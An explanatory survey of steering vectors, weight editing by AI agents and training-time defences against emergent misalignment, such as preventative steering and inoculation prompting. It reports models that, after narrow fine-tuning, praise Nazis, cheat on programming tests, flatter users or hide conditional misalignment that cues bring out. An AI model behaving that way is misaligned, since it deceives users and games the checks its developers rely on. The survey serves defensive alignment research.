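The layer's MLP block computes intermediate numbers m from its input and multiplies them by an output matrix, W_d. Fine-tuning can change both m and W_d. Steering before the block changes only m, so it can't reproduce an update to W_d that adds output in a direction the old matrix couldn't produce. Steering after the block can, in principle, reproduce any change to the block's output. But the block's output is only part of the layer's output, because the rest of the residual stream bypasses the block. Adila and Cooper measured the MLP part at between 40% and 70% of the total, depending on the layer.

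Adding a constant vector just before or just after the two parts join gives the same sum. The position matters when a steering module computes the vector from its input, because a module placed after the join can read the whole stream.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), Adila, Cooper and colleagues trained small modules of this kind after every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The modules had about 0.04% as many parameters as the model, and on average came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on six tests of reasoning and general knowledge. With only one constant vector per layer, the average shortfall was between 1.7 and 4.7 points. On a test of nested list operations, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell 11.8 points short.

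Neither method alone can produce some functions that the two can produce together. Suppose the part that bypasses the block is a number x, the block computes F(x), which is x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and the layer returns x + F(x). The target is 2x + F(x), which is 3 when x = 1 and −2 when x = −1. Rescaling the block's output, as fine-tuning of W_d does, can give 3 in the first case but leaves −1 in the second. Rescaling the whole sum, as steering after the join does, can give 3 in the first case but gives −1.5 in the second. Halving F(x) and then doubling the sum gives 2x + F(x) in both cases.

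Adila and colleagues trained their modules by gradient descent on examples of each task. They didn't have to name a concept for a module to learn, and what it learned may not match any concept people can name. The modules' accuracy shows how much steering can express, but a labelled direction, such as one for flattery, will probably achieve less. The theory also covers only small changes.

### Adding and subtracting trained weights

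Variants can also come from weight arithmetic. A developer fine-tunes a model for one trait and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference, ΔW, works like a steering vector in the space of weights. Adding half of it should give a milder version of the trait, and subtracting it should suppress the trait. Differences for several traits can be mixed:

W(s) = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

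In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) converted such mixtures into steering vectors. They calculated how fast each number in a layer's activation changes as s₁ increases from zero, and averaged these rates over many prompts. The average is a vector for the first trait, and vectors for different traits can be added.

The conversion keeps only the part of the change that is proportional to s. If two successive layers each multiply their input by 1 + s, together they multiply the first layer's input by 1 + 2s + s², but the steering vector keeps only 1 + 2s. At s = 0.1, this gives a factor of 1.20 instead of 1.21, but at s = 1 it gives 3 instead of 4.

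Kunda and colleagues taught three models three stylistic habits: far-fetched analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then asked for the habits alone and in combination, and used a classifier to check whether each one appeared in the replies.

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from contrasting examples | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
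| Vectors from fine-tuned weights | 19.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Mixing the fine-tuned weights | 74.8% | 94.4% | 70.6% | 79.9% |

The last two rows use the paper's own refined mixing method, which adds correction terms. Plain arithmetic on the weights reached 78.2%. The comparison gives mixing an advantage, because mixing changed every layer while the steering methods acted on only one. Even so, the gap for analogies is very large. Perhaps a constant change at one layer is too crude for analogies, which have to hold together across the reply, whereas bullet points only involve local layout. The better vectors also took more work to make, since each trait needed a fine-tuning run on roughly 10,000 synthetic examples.

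### Weight-space programming

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (published 2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights, without gradients or a training loop. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

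The original model scored so badly because it kept repeating the same few lines of reasoning, and 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra fixed this, using the logs that the MIT team had released.

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair with one productive piece of reasoning and one that went round in circles. It ran them through the model, averaged the activations for each kind, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the loop direction u. Apart from the averaging over tokens, this is the recipe for a steering vector. It then edited the MLP output matrices in two layers:

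W' = W − αuuᵀW.

This is the rank-one edit with v = u and s = Wᵀu, so the size of the push depends on how strongly the layer is already writing along u. At α = 1 the layer stops writing along u at all, and at α = 6 whatever it used to write is multiplied by −5. Astra tried several settings on fresh batches of practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
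| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| The 64 columns per layer that write most along u, α = 6 | 55% |

Each row is a variant of the same model. The poor result for a random direction is good evidence that u matters and that disturbing the layers isn't enough.

Takehi and colleagues presented the result as a sign that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. The next day, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the post mixed different techniques. Astra read raw weights in some of the post's other experiments, and could tell which game a tiny network had learned to play, but it repaired Qwen by writing Python programs.

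On 17 November, Wang, Hsu and colleagues at UC San Diego published *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. They showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. They improved on the edit by training a "sensing vector", which serves as s and sets the steering strength. They also noted that the prompt had included looping as a possible problem, although Astra had to find the remedy. In their view, Astra acted like a clever researcher applying a known method, and its best idea was to build u from short synthetic texts, which worked much better than using Qwen's real rollouts.

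Barry had already replaced most of the search with a standard optimisation method. Given Astra's direction, his program took a couple of minutes to choose which columns to change and by how much, compared with about eight hours for Astra. Its edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's, and the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% with Astra's edit in the same test. When the direction came from the model's own rollouts, with no other language model involved, the score was 47.8%.

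Syed tested ordinary training for comparison. Changing only 140 weights, chosen by gradient, raised the model's score from 15.4% to 39.0% with a 4,096-token limit. With 1,398 weights, 50 training examples and about two minutes on one GPU were enough. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights failed (16.3%), but training 139,750 worked (43.4%), and that is about as many as Astra edited. So for this fault, the small number of edited weights is less impressive than it sounds.

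His edit and Astra's work differently. Syed's pushes the model to finish early, and Astra's lets it reason for a long time. He then combined them at several strengths, with the full limit of 32,768 tokens, and counted only answers that were both finished and correct:

| Variant | Accuracy | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Syed's edit, 139,750 weights | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
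| Syed's edit at half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's plus a quarter of Syed's | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |
| Astra's plus half of Syed's | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
| Astra's plus all of Syed's | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |

The best combination of edits scores ten points higher than Astra's edit and uses about half as many tokens, but adding Syed's edit at full strength removes the whole gain. Nobody could have determined the right strength by inspecting the weights.

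### Repairing a fault and adding an ability

An edit repairs a fault if the model could already do the task under some other condition, as Qwen3.5-0.8B could. With its reasoning mode switched off, the unedited model answers directly and gets 41.0% on MATH-500. Neither edit improves these direct answers. Syed's edited models score between 40% and 41%, and Astra's 37%. Syed also ran the unedited model on reasoning that his edited model had completed. In 94% of cases, the unedited model would have stopped at the same place, so it can stop when its reasoning is complete but rarely gets that far. The scores above 41% probably come from long reasoning that the loops had prevented.

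The gains mostly disappear when there is no loop to break. Takehi and colleagues found that Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to an ability but can't add an ability that the model lacks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeated the Qwen experiment with Claude. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports 14 runs on seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen. On problems that Astra had not seen, the 0.8-billion-parameter model gained 29 points in mathematics and 37 in following instructions, but only 4 on a set of hard science questions. Astra kept the original weights in six runs. One edit to the 9-billion-parameter model raised its mathematics score by 30 points during development but lowered its score on unseen problems from 97.70% to 97.35%.

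Qwen3.5-0.8B can also read images, and Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) used this in *Edits Without Abilities* to test the idea on faults with different causes. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks, including reading handwriting, transcribing pages and solving visual maths problems, and kept the final test data on a separate machine.

The successful edits changed how the model writes. On scanned English pages, the model usually began its answer as a web page, which did not match the reference text. An edit to the choice of first token helped cut the character error rate from 0.67 to 0.36. On English handwriting, the agent noticed that the reference transcripts put a space before each punctuation mark, and made the model do the same. The word error rate fell from 0.35 to 0.20, but the character error rate barely changed because the model read the words no better than before.

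Arabic handwriting is the clearest test of whether an edit can add a skill the model lacks, since the model reads it badly. The agent calculated that even perfectly boosting the model's most likely next token would raise the chance of a correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. A smaller run lowered the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66 by making the model write more consistently what it could already partly read, but a longer run raised the error rate to 0.90. Ordinary training on similar data does teach small models to read Arabic.

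In mathematics, the agent made the model more concise because the practice set-up cut replies off at 256 tokens and about two thirds of them hit that limit. This helped on practice problems, but accuracy on the separate test fell from 24.8% to 19.9% in one run and 17.1% in the other, because harder questions need longer reasoning.

In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited a small mathematics model. On differential equations, the edits raised the score for matching the reference notation but did not change the share of correct solutions. The agent also improved the model's ability to sort online comments into seven emotions, a result that is harder to classify as either a repair or a new ability. The test score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed and false labels across the classes, rose from 0.100 to between 0.396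 and 0.451.

A higher share of valid labels does not explain the whole gain, so the edit did more than repair formatting. Koltcov and colleagues got a similar score, 0.424, by fitting a simple classifier to labelled comments and writing it into weight rows that the agent had chosen. The activations must therefore have contained usable information about emotion that the model wasn't turning into correct answers. The edit only connected information the network had already computed to the words it produces, though a user would reasonably call the result a new skill. Reading Arabic would take new computation at an earlier stage, and no edit to the vision part of the model survived in any of Hennara and colleagues' runs.

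### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model edit itself, without a stronger editor. They gave it its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems, a Python session and 20 forward passes. The software blocked any call that would compute a gradient or run an optimiser.

The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. As with Astra's edit, the gain came with fewer answers running out of tokens. In one example, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times, so this edit also seems mostly to have repaired a fault. In five of the first eight sessions under the same rules, the model withdrew its edit after a final check on reserved problems. Each submitted edit replaced the one in use and raised accuracy, but every session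 started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one.

They also introduced an undisputed fault into a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy could solve almost no problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and wrote new values into it. The copy then solved 33% of the mathematics problems and recovered 83% of its original accuracy on image tasks that were not used in the repair.

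Smaller models in the family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew edits that had broken it, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. There were too few sessions at each size to tell how large a model must be to succeed, but the failures suggest that a poorly tested edit can easily destroy a model.

### Editing an explanation instead of a vector

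In all these methods the expert works with numbers, but *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) lets a person edit a sentence instead. It builds on natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models that translate between activations and text. The verbalizer writes an explanation of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. In the original work on these autoencoders, researchers changed a planned rhyme word in an explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model at that one token.

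Vitenko wanted a direction that works on any problem and chose to reduce the checking that reasoning models do before they answer. In rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B, the model already had the right answer before 43% of the paragraphs where it began to doubt its answer, and 97% of those checks changed nothing.

He took one correct solution and found 35 places where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". At each place the verbalizer explained the activation, and the last paragraph of its explanation predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed one predicting that the solution would simply continue. If e is the original explanation and e* the edited one, the change it calls for is

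δ = R(e*) − R(e),

where R is the reconstructor. He scaled the 35 differences to length 1, averaged them, and scaled the average to length 1 again to get a single direction, N. While the model reasons, the method adds N at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h' = h + α‖h‖N.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so at α = 1, which he used for the small model, the push is as long as the activation. A plain bias could not reproduce the push because it applies only at paragraph breaks.

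On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. After Vitenko fitted a translation between the models' activation spaces and tuned the strength, the same direction cut tokens by 30% to 35% on larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion parameters. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every size. At full strength, the small model switched into Chinese in 37% of rollouts on hard problems.

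This is an attractive form of expert-guided editing because the expert writes down what should happen next and doesn't need hundreds of labelled pairs. However, somebody must first train the autoencoder on hundreds of thousands of activations, and the translation loses information. The reconstructor recovered 63% of the variation between activations on ordinary text, but only 30% on reasoning. One explanation correctly described a contradiction in the solution and then quoted a sentence that the solution did not contain.

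Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer's explanations were necessary. Two hand-written sentences, one about doubting and one about continuing, might have given the same direction. The wording of the explanations also did not reliably control the effect. Subtracting N produced more doubting paragraphs, as expected, but a direction built by editing the explanations to predict doubt did not produce more of them.

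The direction also doesn't distinguish useful checks from useless ones. A separate probe could predict fairly well whether a check was about to correct a wrong answer. Given one such check and one other paragraph, it ranked them correctly 84% of the time. Vitenko tried two versions of the method that were more selective, but neither saved more tokens for the same loss of accuracy.

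## Controlled experiments that intervene during fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to prevent a model from learning a trait during training, rather than removing it afterwards. They usually test this by fine-tuning the same model in two separate runs on data known to teach the trait, one with a defence and one without. The runs differ only in the defence, so comparing them isolates its effect when training on that kind of data.

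### Emergent misalignment as a test case

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). This spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task is called emergent misalignment, and some of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined showed it.

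Training data can produce this effect without looking harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it with answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), models became more malicious, sycophantic and prone to invent facts after training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

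Emergent misalignment is a useful test because the narrow habit and the model's general character can be measured separately. A good defence stops the habit from spreading beyond the task while still letting the model learn the task from the data.

### Preventative steering

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced preventative steering in July 2025. It works like this:

1. A person names a trait and describes it. A language model then writes system prompts that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, and questions that tend to bring it out.
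2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit their prompt.
3. The researchers compute the persona vector from the two sets of answers in the same way as the flattery vector, except that they average over whole replies instead of a single letter.
4. They fine-tune the model on data that would normally teach the trait, and add the persona vector to the residual stream throughout.
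5. They stop adding the vector and test the model.

Anthropic tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination, or making things up). They compared it with fine-tuning normally and subtracting the vector afterwards. Both methods reduced the traits, but steering after training could lower the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering lowered it little or not at all.

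The pirate example showed how a push towards a trait during training can keep it out of the weights. A similar toy model shows how the result depends on the strength of the push. Let c be how far training has moved the model's own activations along the persona vector, and suppose the data fit best when the total amount of the trait is 1. With a steering strength of α, the loss is

(1 − c − α)².

Training changes c until the loss is zero, so c ends at 1 − α. The pull on c (the negative slope of the loss) starts at 2(1 − α).

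| α | Loss before training | Initial pull on c | c after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The row for α = 1 matches the pirate example. At α = 2 the vector adds too much of the trait, so training pushes the weights away from it, and once the vector is removed the model shows less of the trait than it did at the start. If real models behave like this, a strong vector should raise the loss, make training push against the trait, and even remove a trait the model already had.

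### What the vector costs

In a follow-up, the persona-vector researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Training a model to state facts it did not know before may also make it more likely to state things that nobody knows.

Fine-tuning on the new facts did increase hallucination, and both kinds of steering could bring it back to its original level. The model answered about 6% of questions on the new facts correctly before fine-tuning and 93% after it. Steering after training cut this to 37%, while preventative steering cut it to 79%. Preventative steering therefore preserved much more of what the training was meant to teach, but it still lost 14 points, and this loss did not show up in MMLU scores.

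They also steered while training on correct medical answers, which don't teach any of the three traits. MMLU scores barely changed. Sycophancy and hallucination were above zero before training and fell to about zero, roughly consistent with the bottom row of the toy table.

MMLU tests knowledge, which can stay the same while a model's behaviour changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured how often three models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, as the steering strength rose from 0 to 3. Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89% to 100% for the trait in question.

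| Model | Trait | Trait at strength 3 | Harmful compliance at 0 | Harmful compliance at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

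The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths in any one series, and coherence stayed steady, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the edit's largest effect.

The effect happens to be welcome here, but part of it may be repair, because training on the hallucination data had badly damaged refusals. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after that training, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Steering with the sycophancy vector produced small changes, and in every model at least one of the three safety tests improved while another got worse. Each figure comes from a single run.

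The modest reductions in the traits themselves are harder to reconcile with the earlier results. The difference may be due to Tang and colleagues steering at one layer, whereas the new-facts experiment steered at all layers.

### Removing the direction instead of adding it

Casademunt and colleagues proposed a different intervention in the same month, called concept ablation fine-tuning. It also works on activations and also stops when training does. But instead of adding a direction, it deletes one. If v has length 1, the model trains with

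h' = h − (h·v)v.

Scaling the flattery vector (2, 1) to length 1 gives v. Removing the component along v changes an activation of (3, 2) to (−0.2, 0.4). Later layers can't use that direction during training, and no gradient flows through it, so the model has to learn the task another way.

The researchers can find the directions by first fine-tuning a model in the ordinary way, comparing its activations with those of the original, and extracting the main directions of change. They interpret these directions, pick out the ones that look undesirable, and fine-tune the original model again with those directions deleted. This reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code in tests with one Qwen model and one Mistral model.

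Preventative steering is meant to supply the trait during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't need to learn it, while concept ablation is meant to stop the model from using the trait's direction. In practice the two can overlap, because a component of zero is not a neutral amount of a trait. In the invented flattery data, even the average candid answer, (2, 2), has a component of 2.7 along v, so setting it to zero is a strong push away from flattery. The persona-vector researchers found the reverse for evil and sycophancy, where their unmodified models had negative components and setting them to zero pushed the models towards the trait. They suspected that ablation was working as a form of preventative steering.

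Casademunt and colleagues then separately tested the two effects of their method, changing the activations and deleting the gradient. Changing only the activations protected one model almost as well as the full method did, but didn't protect the other at all. For the second model, deleting only the gradient recovered most of the benefit. Nobody knows yet why the dominant effect differs between the models.

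Gradient deletion partly succeeded here, but McGrath has warned that a concept deleted from the gradient comes back. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, including McGrath, have since tested such a deletion in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and removed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer. After one pass through the data, the model scored 89.6 out of 100 for evil, compared with 90.0 without the edit.

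The choice of directions may explain the difference. A persona vector is a single direction computed in advance, whereas concept ablation deletes directions that an earlier run of the same fine-tuning is known to have used.

### Asking for the trait in words

Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards, needs no access to the model's internals.

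Tan and colleagues showed the idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Adding the single line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about odd tastes, and the models still learned the narrow habits.

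An inoculation prompt has to describe the trait. A prompt about insecure code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the insecurity did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to associate "Alice" with answering in capitals and "Bob" with answering in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after that training. The researchers conclude that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change.

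A second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on other faults, including cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the visible test. Even when the training data consisted entirely of such cheats, two of four inoculation prompts produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original model.

The results for sycophancy were more sensitive to the wording of the instruction. Gemma 2B was trained on conversations in which the user proposes a solution that is always right and the model praises it. This training also teaches the model to agree with wrong solutions. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly did not reduce the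 agreement.

Wichers and colleagues suggest testing candidate prompts on the model before fine-tuning and choosing the one that elicits the bad behaviour most strongly. In four settings, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This method did not help with a base model that didn't already follow instructions.

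### How the two defences differ inside the model

A prompt and a vector both supply the trait during training, so they could be two forms of one method. Grant and colleagues compared them in a study first released in April 2026. To compare them at similar strengths, they trained on malicious answers written in capitals and measured how much the model still learned the harmless habit of writing in capitals under each defence. They chose a steering strength of 2 and three inoculation prompts used at random.

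| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, malicious data | No defence | Inoculation | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull along the evil vector at the start | +0.0122 | +0.0023 | −0.0214 |
| Loss on the data at the start | 3.703 | 3.358 | 3.968 |
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Effect on a model that was already evil | – | −0.7 | −61.0 |

The pull is the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which training would move the activations. The last row gives the difference relative to the same model trained further without a defence.

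Preventative steering behaves like the α = 2 row in the toy table. It reverses the pull, raises the loss, and removes much of a trait the model already had. The prompts reduce both the loss and the pull, but they don't reverse the pull and barely change an existing trait. A single fixed prompt works somewhat better than a random choice of three. In a milder model, it lowered the trait score from 34.3 to 25.6, while preventative steering lowered it to 2.1.

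But the toy model underestimates the strength needed. The real loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and the pull changed sign just below that, as the toy model predicts. Training at that point should teach no evil, but the evil score still reached 63.3 at a strength of 1 and fell to 2.8 only at a strength of 9. The persona vector seems to supply only part of the trait. Forcing the pull to point away from evil at every layer kept the score at 0.5, so the direction matters, but Grant and colleagues could not do this for more than one pass through the data without the model losing coherence.

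At the settings in the table, each defence also unintentionally blocked about half of the capital letters. Stronger settings removed nearly all of the evil behaviour, but also most of the capital letters.

Neither defence works better in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score ended at 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with steering. For hallucination on a small Qwen3 model, steering only lowered the score from 99.2 to 98.5, and the pull along the vector was already slightly negative before steering. A developer can measure this pull in advance with little compute. The measurement correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. The prediction failed once, when a hallucination vector strongly reversed the pull but barely protected the model.

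### Rivals that need no interpretability

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. Averaged over the four, the percentages of replies come out as follows:

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Harmful on the trained topic | Incoherent on general questions |
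|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Selected ordinary data, 5% extra | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The third column measures whether the model still learned what the data taught, so a high figure means the defence was selective. This matters even when the data is harmful, because a defence that blocks this learning might block something useful in another dataset. Preventative steering stopped the spread best but also suppressed some of the narrow learning. It did no damage on harmless tasks and even helped on questions in Faroese, whereas the drift penalty completely prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators. In a small reinforcement learning test, however, preventative steering was the method that stopped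 a model from improving at mathematics.

Kaczér and colleagues prefer the method in the last row. They scored ordinary question-and-answer pairs by how much less probability a deliberately misaligned model assigned to the answer than an aligned model did. They then mixed the pairs with the largest gap, excluding refusals, into the training data. This method uses no directions or features, and on these figures it is the baseline an interpretability-based defence has to beat.

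However, mixing in harmless data can leave misalignment that the usual tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Well under 1% of its answers on the usual tests were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning that the bad behaviour remains and cues resembling the training data bring it out. Kaczér and colleagues chose their extra data more carefully, which may help, but the high figures for the trained topic show that their models also kept the harmful behaviour there.

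Inoculated models have a similar problem, and the cue can seem harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the inoculated models nearly always claimed to be Hitler. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In another experiment, training on the model's own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the restored prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%.

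*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) nevertheless calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment. Preventative steering leaves no training phrase for a user to put back in the prompt, because a user can't type a steering vector into a chat window. But its protection still depends partly on context. Grant and colleagues found that most of the evil that remained after either defence disappeared when they tested the model under a different system prompt from the one used in training. Testing only under that other prompt would therefore have made both defences look better than they were.

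### Traits planted in a real training pipeline

Most of the datasets in these experiments consisted entirely of bad examples. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by using Dolci, the open post-training data behind Olmo 3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on it, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by preference training, and planted a trait in about 5% of the data at each stage. To do this, they rewrote 87,000 demonstrations and replaced 13,680 preference pairs with ones in which the preferred reply showed the trait and the rejected reply was neutral.

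Each experiment planted one of five traits: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, or a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations. In the goblin experiment, a small dose was enough to make half of the replies to a suite of test questions mention goblins.

They then repeated the preference training with one of four interventions: steering towards the trait, inoculation prompting, a reward penalty based on the trait's direction, or token filtering, which drops individual words that a probe associates with the trait. The first three share a form. For one pair of replies, the loss is

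−log σ(βΔ + λΔA),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply, and ΔA measures how much more of the trait the preferred reply shows. The size of the update is proportional to σ(−(βΔ + λΔA)). At the start Δ is zero. Without an intervention the factor is σ(0) = 0.5. If λΔA = 2, because the preferred reply is full of goblins, the factor falls to 0.12, and the pair teaches about a quarter as much. If the goblins are in the rejected reply, it rises to 0.88, and the pair teaches more than usual. This is how the same method can block a trait or strengthen its opposite.

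Most of the interventions worked well on the planted traits, but token filtering fell short on every trait except goblins. A filter can remove the word "goblin", but formality depends on sentence structure and the absence of contractions as much as on individual words, so much of it remains after filtering.

### An audit of the Dolci preference data

Bhalla and colleagues found the physics sycophancy described earlier in the original Dolci data, where nobody had planted anything. To audit the data, they sorted the SAE's features into 814 groups of features that tend to be active together, and about 260,000 preference pairs into 512 groups with similar subject matter. For each combination of feature group and subject, they checked whether the features were more strongly associated with preferred replies in that subject than in the rest of the data. As an invented example, suppose refusal features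 appear in 30% of preferred replies about weapons and 50% of rejected ones, a gap of −20 percentage points, while the gap in the rest of the data is −5 points. The difference of −15 points suggests that training on the data would make the model refuse less on this subject.

Across feature groups, these differences predicted about 90% of the variation in how much training changed the model's replies (R² = 0.9). A second version of the analysis, which looked for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, had a lower R² of 0.58, probably because many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data.

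The audit found preference pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become easier to misuse after preference training. Besides the physics sycophancy, it found that the data rewarded questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and adding links, almost all of them invented, to responses on sensitive topics.

The attempts to correct all this went less smoothly than the work on planted traits:

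- **Safeguards.** Penalising the reward restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and mostly without extra refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it. Steering on the preferred replies weakened the refusal direction itself, as if training had learned to work around the push. Steering on the rejected replies worked better.
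- **Formatting.** Preference training had made the model fond of bold text, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal rules. Targeting one of them usually reduced the others too, because a probe trained to detect bold text was largely detecting decoration in general. SAE features were more precise but removed less.
- **Behaviours tied to a subject.** For physics sycophancy, fan fiction, benchmark recognition and invented links, the best intervention reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

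General sycophancy hardly changed. It was already high after supervised fine-tuning, and a stronger penalty only brought it back to that level before the model's other abilities began to suffer, as expected from the reweighting formula. Fan fiction followed a similar pattern. The researchers filtered the offending examples out of the preference data, but the supervised data contained a much larger cluster of the same kind, and training still amplified the behaviour.

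### Why natural traits are harder

The experiments applied the same kinds of intervention to planted and natural traits, on the same data and, in part, the same model, so the gap in results probably comes from the traits themselves. A planted trait has the advantage that the researchers know it exists and can describe it exactly. It also varies independently of everything else, because they wrote each pair to differ in that respect. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted replies and the examples used to compute the trait's direction, so the direction was bound to fit well, and it separated replies with and without the trait almost perfectly.

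Physics sycophancy lacks these advantages. It is rare, somebody had to discover it, and it overlaps with politeness, general sycophancy and a willingness to speculate, some of which a developer would want to keep. The datasets used for emergent misalignment are artificial in another way, because every example pushes in the same direction, which gives a defence a strong and steady signal to cancel. A high success rate on either kind of data shows that a method can work when the developer has the right direction and the trait is distinct from related traits, but not how often those conditions hold for habits a model picks up by accident.

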